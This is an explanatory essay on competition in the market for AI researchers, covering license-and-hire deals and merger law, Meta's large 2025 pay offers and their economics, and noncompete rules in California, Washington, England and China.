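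The European Commission never assessed the effects of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It found that the deal involved "all assets necessary to transfer Inflection's position" in chatbots and AI models to Microsoft, and that Inflection had then turned to a different business. But Inflection was too small to meet the EU's thresholds, so the Commission could review the deal only if member states asked it to. Seven did, but in September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves, and the seven withdrew their requests.

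Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, had previously doubted that it could review the hiring of key employees at all, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. After reading the contracts between Microsoft and Inflection, it described the deal as a "de facto takeover" but could not act because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. German law counts only what a company already does in the country, though a commentary on LexBlog mentions a proposal to count possible or future activities as well.

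Fridman takes these decisions as encouragement for US regulators. They show that an authority can describe such a deal as a merger without absurd results. However, "enterprise" is a broader term than "assets", and the American agencies would have to win the argument under their own statute. In Germany and Brussels, the difficulty was instead that rules based on a company's current sales miss a startup whose value lies in what it might do next.

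### Would the startup have become a rival?

The main competition argument against license-and-hire deals is that they remove future rivals. A startup with few customers may still be one of the handful of companies able to challenge the leaders. If a leader hires away its researchers, the startup can no longer do so, even though it still exists as a company.

Section 7 is meant to deal with this kind of threat by prohibiting acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". A court therefore has to compare the likely future with the deal to the likely future without it, called the counterfactual, which nobody will ever observe.

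NAAG cites *General Dynamics* (1974), in which the government objected to a merger of coal producers on the basis of their past output. The Supreme Court looked instead at what the acquired company could sell in future. Most of its coal was already used up or promised to customers, so it was a much weaker competitor than its past output suggested. NAAG points out that, by the same reasoning, a startup's tiny market share may understate its importance if it has the researchers and technology to grow.

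In the second case, *Illumina* (2023), a company that sells gene-sequencing equipment bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Only one such test was on sale, but several companies were racing to develop others. A federal appeals court accepted that these companies were already competing in research and development. By the same logic, AI companies could be competitors before they have products to sell. The comparison is imperfect because Illumina was buying a customer rather than a rival, and the fear was that it would favour Grail over the other companies that needed its equipment.

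This reasoning gives no easy answer for Inflection. Less than a year before the deal, investors had valued the company at $4 billion, which suggests that they thought it might become a serious competitor, but its user numbers suggested otherwise. The CMA compared the deal with a future in which Inflection carried on much as before, and found no substantial loss of competition even without assuming that the company would have collapsed.

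A deeper difficulty is how likely success has to be. Suppose a dominant company takes the teams of ten startups, each of which had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming a major rival. Looked at separately, every one of them would probably have failed. But the chance that at least one would have succeeded is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

A court that asks whether each startup would *probably* have become a rival would approve all ten deals. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies partly address this by saying they may examine a series of acquisitions together. That helps against one company that makes many deals, but it helps less in AI, where Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have each made only one or two of the best-known ones.

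Waiting for more evidence does not necessarily help. The FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after the deals closed, and it had unusually frank emails as evidence. In one, Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote that "what we're really buying is time", meaning a year or more before anyone could match Facebook's scale. The FTC still lost at trial. The judge found that Meta's services had by then come to resemble TikTok and YouTube, so the FTC's market definition no longer made sense. That finding does not show what an independent Instagram would have become. Delay would be a bigger problem in AI, where markets change faster.

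### Is competing for staff a harm?

Competition law normally encourages companies to recruit each other's employees, and treats agreements not to do so as a likely offence because they hold down pay. From that point of view, Microsoft made seventy people better offers and they accepted. Microsoft also told the CMA that AI teams often move between established companies and startups, and that some of those startups have grown into strong competitors.

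Fridman answers that a company that only wanted to hire people would not also pay their former employer hundreds of millions of dollars. She compares the fees with the largest upfront payment for a drug license as of 2018, which was $240 million. The size of the payments does suggest that the buyers wanted more than a non-exclusive license. But one thing they wanted was protection from lawsuits, which an employer that hires a whole team needs even if it doesn't intend to take over the startup's market. A high fee therefore doesn't show that a deal harms competition.

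A better argument is that these deals could hold down pay for the researchers who do not move. If a few large companies absorb the startups, fewer employers are left to bid for everyone else. Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages in this way monopsony power, and Fridman cites a model by Heski Bar-Isaac and colleagues in which companies buy startups' teams partly to gain it. The effect has been hard to see in frontier AI so far. Meta made its enormous offers in the summer of 2025, after several of these deals had closed. The danger is more plausible for less famous engineers, or for a later period when fewer companies are bidding.

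The claim that the startups would have failed anyway fits Inflection much better than Windsurf. But without the deal, another company, perhaps a Google competitor such as OpenAI, would probably have owned Windsurf, so it still wouldn't have been independent. Groq may be the best candidate for a Section 7 case, since it was developing an alternative to a dominant company's products. Whether it could have sold enough chips to threaten Nvidia's position is also a guess.

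### Did merger control create these deals?

Defenders of the deals also blame regulators, whose slow reviews push companies to find another way to hire the same people. There is much truth in this. Fridman herself attributes the license-and-hire structure to scrutiny of large technology companies, and companies have restructured deals to avoid merger law before. The original Clayton Act covered purchases of shares but not assets, so companies bought assets instead until Congress closed the gap in 1950.

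This explains why the deals are structured this way, but it does not show that they are harmless, since a company that expects its acquisition to pass easily has less reason to avoid review. It is a reason to make review quicker, perhaps with a short deadline for startups that are running out of money. Quicker review would make ordinary acquisitions more attractive, which would usually be better for employees the buyer does not want.

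Tighter rules could also leave those employees worse off. If the duty to notify depends on a large payment to the startup, a buyer can avoid it by paying the startup little or nothing and spending the money on salaries. The researchers would still move, but the investors and remaining staff would lose the payment that now partly compensates them.

The timing of an intervention matters because an authority cannot easily reverse a hire. It could make Meta sell its shares in Scale AI, or make a buyer give up a license, but it could not send Mustafa Suleyman and seventy colleagues back to Inflection. Before a deal closes, it could block the license and the payment, though the employees would still be free to resign. But without the license and a promise not to sue, the buyer may not risk hiring the whole team at once and may settle for the few people it wants most.

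## Why have companies offered single researchers $100 million or more?

A company that wants only a few of a rival's people can make each of them an offer, and these offers have grown much larger. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the best-paid AI specialists earned about $500,000 in 2017, and pay packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 in about 2023. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly promised a 24-year-old researcher up to $100 million for his first year.

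### Meta's hiring spree

Meta released Llama 4, the latest in its series of language models, in April 2025. The model disappointed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The company then delayed a larger model, Behemoth, because its leaders doubted it was good enough. Zuckerberg took over much of the recruiting himself.

Zuckerberg first tried to buy whole companies. Meta approached Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Sutskever refused to sell, and the talks with Thinking Machines failed over price and strategy. Zuckerberg then tried to hire some of their leaders. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in July, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, received one of the largest reported offers.

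By then Meta had bought its stake in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang. On 30 June, Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits in a memo to staff. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human abilities. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted. He wrote to several of them personally, and one researcher thought the message was a hoax and ignored it for days.

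Most of the recruits had recently built models for Meta's competitors. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) lists more than a dozen. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, took charge of the new lab's research agenda. Trapit Bansal had helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Meta had no competitive public model of that kind, so Bansal brought recent know-how that it could not get from published papers. Ruoming Pang had led the team behind Apple's AI models. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, where they helped open its Zurich office, and they then moved together to Meta. Others came from Anthropic and from Google's Gemini team.

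### Which of the figures are reliable?

The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. In June 2025, he said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size and even more in annual pay (Desmarais, 2025, *Meta offering $100 million signing bonuses to OpenAI talent*). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Bosworth also told them Meta was filling a few leadership roles and that the people in them "do command a premium".

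Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman would have liked his staff to think that anyone who left did so for money, and Bosworth was talking to employees who might wonder why they earned so much less. Their accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Some packages could still have been worth $100 million in total. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers and thought they were cheap for what the researchers could produce.

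The table shows the best-known individual cases. The figures come from the *New York Times*, Bloomberg, the *Wall Street Journal* and other press reports. Meta declined to discuss its recruits' pay with Axios.

| Researcher | Came from | Reported offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | Vercept, a startup he co-founded | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | Joined Meta |
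| Ruoming Pang | Apple | $200 million over several years | Joined Meta |
| Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai | OpenAI | $100 million signing bonus | Joined Meta; Beyer called the reports "fake news" |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Had not accepted by August 2025; Meta called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

It is well established that researchers changed companies and that Meta made unusually large offers, but the exact sums are uncertain. The nine-figure packages were at the top of a wide range. The *New York Times* put Meta's offers to staff at OpenAI and Google at anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

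Deitke's case shows the bargaining most clearly. He had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington, worked on the AI model Molmo at the Allen Institute for AI, and co-founded Vercept, which had about ten employees. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes a first offer of about $125 million in shares and cash over four years. He declined, met Zuckerberg, and reportedly accepted twice as much. The final offer was about fifteen times what investors had put into Vercept.

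### What a $100 million package contains

Salary is usually the smallest part of a package this large. A signing bonus is paid in cash at the start, and recruits typically have to repay it if they leave very early. Most of the rest is shares that vest over several years, some of which may depend on conditions such as the share price reaching a target. The figure in newspaper headlines is the total a recruit would receive if they stayed until all the shares vested, every condition was met and they sold at today's price.

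Suppose a researcher accepts a package of $100 million over four years, then leaves after 18 months without meeting any of the special targets. This example shows what she would keep, in millions of dollars.

| Part of the package | Promised | Received after 18 months | Received if the share price has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Signing bonus | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shares vesting evenly over four years | 60 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
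| Shares that depend on targets | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **31.25** | **20** |

If the share price had doubled instead, the vested shares would be worth $45 million, so the headline figure can also be too low. Stock options vary more in value than shares, because an option is worth nothing while the market price is below the employee's purchase price. Axios warns that Meta's packages often relied heavily on options and could lose most of their value if the company's shares fell.

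Meta employees can sell vested shares on any trading day, but employees of an unlisted startup have to wait until the company arranges a sale or joins a stock exchange. Until then, as Seerning points out, their options have only an estimated value based on what the latest investors paid, and nobody has yet offered the employees that money. A $100 million offer from Meta is therefore closer to cash than a $100 million offer from a startup.

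### How Meta's rivals responded

OpenAI lost more well-known researchers than any other company. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something", according to Fortune (2025). The same article put Meta's largest packages above $300 million over four years. OpenAI responded by paying more in shares than its competitors did and by letting new employees' shares vest sooner. It also paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

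A bonus of $1.5 million could not compete with a personal offer from Zuckerberg, but OpenAI could afford to pay it to many people. Faster vesting makes a job more attractive to recruits, but it gives employees less reason to stay because they lose fewer unvested shares by leaving. Google made the same trade-off when it gave leading researchers a special class of options that vest on an accelerated schedule, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*.

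Rising company valuations gave employers a much stronger hold on their staff. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. Before the listing, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91 and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total value of these holdings at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees. That averages almost $44 million each, though early employees hold far more than recent recruits. By one estimate that Cameron cites, about 600 early employees now have more than $100 million, so they reached the sum that caused such a stir in 2025 without a rival having to bid for them.

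A nine-figure offer may mostly replace equity that a researcher would lose by changing jobs. At the first day's closing price, an option to buy a share at $2.91 was worth $94.26. A researcher with a million of these options still unvested would lose about $94 million by leaving Anthropic, so a competitor's $100 million offer would leave them only about $6 million better off. Some of Meta's offers to OpenAI staff may likewise have replaced shares that the recruits had to give up. If so, the headline figures overstate how much Meta valued their work.

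Ordinary pay has risen too. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's wage cost at more than $100,000 per employee per month, or over $1.2 million a year.

An upcoming share listing attracts researchers because those who join beforehand expect to gain the most. Kahn considered whether this was why Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. He doubted it, because both were already rich and Jumper had never seemed to care much about money. The attraction weakens after the listing. Anthropic's shares would have to pass $3,200 for someone who joins at the closing price to earn the same multiple as an employee with a $2.91 option.

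Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asks whether they will now leave, but two weeks of trading is too short a time to tell. Anthropic had worried about job candidates' motives before the listing. Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that it asked them what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

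### How much is a 1% improvement worth?

A single researcher could be worth $100 million a year because frontier developers spend so much on computing. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute for experiments and training runs. If one researcher makes all of that compute 1% more productive, the company gets results that would otherwise have cost another $100 million.

The same calculation explains why pay was so much lower a few years ago. A researcher who made a $50 million budget 1% more effective would have been worth only $500,000 a year.

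The largest developers could plausibly spend $10 billion a year on research compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's listing documents, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spread that over ten years and used only an eighth of it for research, the research share would be $10 billion a year.

The 1% is much harder to defend, and the value also depends on how long the gain lasts and whether the company would have had it anyway. If *C* is the annual spending on research compute, *g* the gain, *t* the number of years and *p* the chance that someone else at the company would have found the same improvement, the expected value is

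*C* × *g* × *t* × (1 − *p*).

With *C* at $10 billion, modest changes in the other numbers move the result a long way.

| Gain | Years | Chance that someone else would have found it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0% | $100 million |
| 1% | 4 | 0% | $400 million |
| 1% | 4 | 75% | $100 million |
| 0.1% | 4 | 50% | $20 million |
| 5% | 2 | 50% | $500 million |

The main reason to doubt this estimate is that someone else might have found the improvement. Good ideas in machine learning often occur to several people at about the same time, and a company that employs a hundred excellent researchers gets less from the next one than it got from the first. A colleague would usually have found the same idea eventually. If a 1% gain is worth $100 million a year and a colleague would have found it six months later, the researcher's contribution is worth $50 million in total, however long the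 researcher stays. Nobody knows in advance who will have the idea, either. A recruit with a one-in-ten chance of producing the 1% gain is worth $10 million a year, before allowing for anything else.

When colleagues can copy a researcher's improvement, it matters less how long the researcher stays. The company can keep using a better data mixture after its inventor resigns, though a competitor may now have it too. But the company loses the judgement that the researcher would have applied to the next problem.

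Even a reliable estimate of a researcher's value would give only the most an employer should pay. The amount it has to pay depends on the next-best offer. If a researcher is worth $100 million a year to Meta and $2 million to everyone else, Meta can hire her for a little over $2 million. Nine-figure pay requires at least two employers with enormous compute budgets, or one such employer and a researcher who would rather not move. Meta doubled its offer when Deitke refused, and may still have paid less than it thought he was worth.

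Defenders of these packages often compare them with capital spending. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* calls high salaries rational for companies that plan to spend tens of billions. The comparison shows that Meta can afford the packages, but not that they are worth the money. Their worth depends on how much extra output the researcher helps the company get from its compute, and no company has published a measurement of this effect for one person.

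### Paying to keep a researcher from a rival

Keeping a researcher from a rival could justify a high price even if the researcher added nothing to the buyer's own work. Suppose a leading company earns 10 without a strong competitor but would earn 4 with one. A rival needs one particular researcher to become strong, and would then earn 3 instead of nothing.

The rival will therefore offer up to 3. The leader will pay up to 6 to prevent the hire, the difference between earning 10 and earning 4. It wins with an offer slightly above 3 and keeps almost 7, even if the researcher produces nothing for the next four years. The leader can outbid its rival because competition would reduce the two companies' combined profit from 10 to 7 if the rival hired the researcher. Most of the lost 3 would go to customers through lower prices or better products.

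But this works only if the rival has no substitute. If two researchers are equally good, the rival can hire whichever one the leader leaves alone, so the leader has to offer each of them at least 3. That costs 6, which is all it could gain. With three such researchers the cost rises to 9, and the leader is better off accepting the competition.

It also fails if the leader already has several strong rivals. Suppose competition has already cut the leader's profit to 4, and one more rival would cut it to 3.5. Blocking the newcomer is then worth only 0.5 to the leader, so a newcomer that expects to earn 1 will outbid it. Each established company would also prefer that another one pay to block the newcomer.

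This makes denial a weak explanation for Meta's offers. In 2025 Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had no dominant position to protect. Taking Zhao from OpenAI may have slowed OpenAI a little, but Google and Anthropic would have gained from that as much as Meta did. Meta's need for know-how it lacked explains the offers better. Denial is a better explanation for retention payments, because when OpenAI pays a researcher to stay, it keeps her work and also keeps what she knows from Meta.

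The example assumes that everyone knows what the rival would do with the researcher, but in Benkert and colleagues' model of talent hoarding, the first bidder has to guess. Hoarding becomes more expensive if the startup's founder can claim a share of the gains, and it stops once that share passes a certain level.

When both firms already know about the team, the hire becomes an auction. Benkert and colleagues find that the worse employer then wins only if the two firms' combined profits are higher when it does, as in the example above, where they are 10 if it wins and 7 if it loses. They think this outcome is unlikely where firms sell identical products, but possible where each has many loyal customers. The auction case applies to Meta, which was mostly bidding for people every lab knew. More competitors do not always make hoarding less common. In one of their examples, it is more common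 with three firms than with two, because the extra firm adds another chance that somebody will use the team well. Each firm's loss becomes too small to be worth preventing only when there are many firms.

Benkert and colleagues also conclude that hoarding talent always leads to at least as much hiring in good times as there would be without it, and can lead to more layoffs in bad ones. A firm that hired a team to deny it to a rival has a reason to keep the team only while the rival could use it. If a downturn hits both firms, the rival is no longer a threat, and the firm may let the team go. They suggest that hoarding contributed to the technology industry's layoffs in 2022, though they accept that rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom also played a part. A researcher who suspects that an employer mainly wants to keep her from a competitor has good reason to ask for cash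 up front.

### Buying the employer to hold down pay

Some ways of capturing researchers don't make them rich. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) model a large company that can either recruit a startup's employee directly or buy the startup first. They assume that very few employers can make full use of her skills, that no other company wants to buy the startup, and that she enjoys working at the startup in a way she would not at the large company.

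Suppose a researcher produces 8 a year at a startup and would produce 10 at a large company. She earns 2, and working at the startup is worth an extra 1 to her. If the large company tries to recruit her, the startup will pay up to 8 to keep her, so she will move only for 9, which leaves the large company a gain of 1.

If it buys the startup instead, it has to pay the owners 6, which is the profit they make from her work. Nobody is left to compete for her, so she still earns 2. The company spends 8 in total and gains 2. The employee loses the startup she liked working for and gets 2 instead of 9.

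The large company can gain from buying the startup even when the purchase is wasteful. Suppose she would produce only 8.5 at the large company, while her work at the startup and her enjoyment of it are together worth 9. The large company could not afford to recruit her directly, but it would still gain 0.5 by buying the startup.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues show that a buyer may prefer the purchase even without her enjoyment, if it can threaten to recruit her after a failed bid. The threat lowers the price that the startup's owners can demand, because they may have to pay her much more to stay. Zuckerberg likewise tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines and then made offers to their leaders, but this did not get him either company at a lower price.

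The model explains why a buyer might pay investors rather than staff. It does not explain offers of $100 million, which go to people who can choose among powerful employers, and it does not describe a star founder like Shazeer. He is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google licensed Character.AI's technology, because he owned shares in the company and Google badly wanted him. The employee in the model has neither shares nor another offer, like the less famous engineers who moved with him.

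### Did Meta pay too much?

All these explanations assume that the buyers judged the researchers' value correctly. But the buyers may have bid too much, which can happen even if nobody's estimate is biased.

Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to any of five companies. None of them knows this, and their estimates fall at random between $20 million and $80 million. From lowest to highest, the five estimates will average $30 million, $40 million, $50 million, $60 million and $70 million. If each company bids up to its own estimate, the bidding stops at about $60 million, when the company with the second-highest estimate drops out. The winner has overpaid by about $10 million, which economists call the winner's curse. A careful bidder avoids it by offering less than its own estimate, but a company that has just released a disappointing model and fears falling further behind may not.

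Researchers' value is unusually hard to estimate because their best work is secret and many people contribute to each new model. Meta could also afford to overpay because it had an enormous advertising business. These conditions make overbidding more likely, but they do not show that it happened. Meta's doubling of its offer to Deitke could mean that it overbid, or that it started low and meant to negotiate.

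Seerning argues instead that the price depends mostly on the buyer's finances. In his view, buyers estimate how much they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher, then pay what their cash flow allows. He says the extra pay goes to whatever is limiting progress at the time, so equally skilled researchers will earn less if progress comes to depend on something else. He notes that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. He expects pay to fall if investors become less willing to cover such gaps.

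However, a fall in pay would not show whether the 2025 offers were a mistake. If companies cut their compute budgets, a 1% improvement would be worth less, so even a company that had valued its researchers correctly would reduce its offers. A fall in pay while compute budgets kept growing would be a clearer sign of overbidding, although better substitutes for human researchers could also lower pay.

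## Can an employer stop a researcher from joining a rival?

A contract can delay a researcher's move to a rival or make it riskier, but the length of the delay depends mainly on where the researcher works. In California, a researcher can usually resign from OpenAI on Friday and join Anthropic on Monday, while in London, Google can reportedly keep a senior researcher from joining a competitor for a year.

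The table gives the position in December 2026 in four places where large AI developers employ researchers.

| Place | Developers there | Can a noncompete bind a researcher? | Must the employer pay for the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | No | – |
| Washington State | Microsoft, Amazon | Yes, above a salary threshold | Only after a layoff |
| England | Google DeepMind | Yes, if it is reasonable | No |
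| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | Yes, for up to two years | Yes |

### California's ban

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), its Supreme Court confirmed that even a narrow one is void. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 made it illegal for an employer to include such a term in a contract, wherever the employee signed it. A researcher who moves from Seattle to San Francisco can therefore ask a California court to ignore a Washington noncompete, although a court in Washington might not agree.

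The main exception is that people who sell a business may promise the buyer not to compete. A company that buys a startup outright can ask its founders for this promise. In a license-and-hire deal, the founders usually sell no shares, so the exception probably doesn't apply and the hiring company has to rely on pay that vests over several years.

### The national ban that never took effect

In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned almost all noncompetes in the United States, except existing ones with senior executives. The agency estimated that 30 million workers had signed a noncompete. Ryan, a tax consultancy in Texas, sued to stop the rule, and the US Chamber of Commerce joined the case. That August, about two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Dallas set it aside nationwide, finding that the FTC had no authority to make it.

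The FTC appealed, but its leadership changed with the new administration. On 5 September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop the appeal and accept the ruling. Ferguson and Holyoak (2025), who had both voted against the rule in 2024, objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that it overrode the laws of all fifty states. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 8 September in *Ryan, L.L.C. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

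The FTC can still challenge individual employers. Steptoe's *FTC abandons national noncompete rule but employer compliance risks remain* gives the example of Gateway Services, a pet cremation company. The agency filed a complaint against the company the day before dropping the appeal. But noncompetes "will remain a state law issue", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The FTC's Noncompete Saga Comes to an End*.

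The rule's defeat made little difference to the Californian developers, which couldn't use noncompetes anyway. It mattered more for Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in Washington State. In 2025, Washington banned noncompetes only for employees earning less than about $123,000, and AI researchers usually earn far more. Some states have loosened their restrictions. Florida now allows four-year noncompetes, according to Insurance Journal's *Hedge Funds Get Jittery on Prospect of UK's Noncompete Ban* (2025).

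### A year's leave in London

Google DeepMind is based in London, where English law gives it more power over departing staff than Google has in California. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes noncompetes that keep researchers, especially those working on the Gemini models, from joining competitors for months. Some senior researchers reportedly face a year of paid garden leave. The reports rely largely on former employees' accounts. Google told Business Insider that it used noncompetes selectively, to protect its legitimate interests.

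Garden leave and noncompetes both keep a researcher from joining a competitor. During garden leave she is still an employee, so the company has to keep paying her salary and she still owes it loyalty. A noncompete starts after the job ends. She can usually take work that doesn't compete with her old employer, such as a university post, but English law does not require that employer to pay her during the restriction.

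An English court will not enforce a noncompete unless the employer shows that it is reasonable. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Courts are likely to accept a noncompete longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases. Many clauses might fail in court, but the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs, so employees often obey terms that a judge would not enforce. Microsoft or OpenAI could easily cover those costs for a researcher it wanted, while a startup with ten employees might not risk having to pay them.

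Employees and founders have pressed the government to change the law. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about their contracts. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

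Reform has been slow. In 2023 the previous government promised to limit noncompetes to three months, but did not act. The 2025 working paper reopened the question with four options: a time limit, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below a threshold combined with a time limit above it. In its February 2026 response, the CMA supported the combined option, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026).

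On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses, but he gave no details of how the law would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Financial and consulting lobby groups asked him to reform the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Later that month the Budget gave employers little clarity about the government's employment law priorities (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). A report on 5 November still described the proposals as "upcoming" (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe*). Until Parliament passes a law, the existing test of reasonableness applies.

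Whether AI researchers benefit will depend on the details of the law. A ban on noncompetes below a salary threshold would help hairdressers and nursery staff but probably nobody who trains frontier models. A complete ban could also achieve little if employers made more use of garden leave, as the headline of Ward-Brennan's *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026) predicts. Burnham has said that the law will also deal with long notice periods, which make long garden leave possible. Employers who switched to garden leave would at least have to pay researchers while they waited.

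### Two years in China

China's Labour Contract Law allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last up to two years, and the employer must pay monthly compensation. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, a former employee who has complied can usually claim 30% of their previous average pay. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the employee can ask a court to end the restriction.

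In 2025 the Supreme People's Court added that a noncompete does not bind an employee who never had access to the employer's secrets. This helps many ordinary workers, but a researcher who helped design a leading model would struggle to argue that she had no such access. On paper, a Chinese developer can keep her away from competitors for longer than DeepMind reportedly does, for less than a third of her former pay. The government, rather than the employer, imposes exit bans.

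### What a year away costs

A former DeepMind employee quoted by TechRepublic said of a year's wait, "That's forever in AI." The cost depends on how quickly a researcher's know-how goes out of date. Suppose it loses half its value every *h* months. After a delay of *t* months, the share of its value that remains is

(1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

If a researcher's know-how loses half its value every six months, a 12-month delay halves it twice, a loss of three quarters. The table shows the loss for other delays and rates of decline.

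| Delay | Value halves every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% lost | 16% | 8% |
| 6 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 24 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |

Nobody has measured how quickly a researcher's knowledge loses value, and the rate depends on the kind of knowledge. The best data mixture for this year's model may be useless in a year, while a talent for spotting bad experiments lasts much longer. If half of a researcher's value comes from know-how that loses half its value every six months, and the rest doesn't fade at all, a year's delay reduces her total value by 37.5%.

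A year's delay hurts the researcher more than it helps her old employer. If the employer has a six-month lead, competitors will probably catch up to where it was when she left before the year is over. The second six months therefore protect little of what she knew when she left, though they still keep her from working for a competitor. A researcher on garden leave also produces nothing for anyone.

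She may also lose the new job because of the delay. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" the former DeepMind employee asked. A large developer might wait, since it will still need good researchers next year, but a startup that has to release a model before its money runs out probably won't.

### Suing over secrets

Even in California, an employer can sue a former employee who takes its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Source code, a data mixture or a record of failed experiments can qualify. A researcher can break the law by using a secret she has memorised, even if she copied no files. But the law does not cover general skill, so she can take much of her tacit knowledge with her.

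Trade-secret law rarely stops someone from taking a new job. An exception was *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a manager from working for a competitor for several months, because he could hardly have done the job without using PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject this reasoning. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also bars judges from blocking a job merely because of what the person knows.

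An employer can sometimes restrict a researcher's move to a rival if it has evidence that the researcher copied confidential files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. Rita Lin, a judge in California, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which briefly had much the same effect as a noncompete.

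xAI had less success against OpenAI itself, which it sued the following month. It claimed that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain secrets behind Grok, xAI's chatbot. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that the complaint concerned eight former employees. xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say that the recruiter had told them to.

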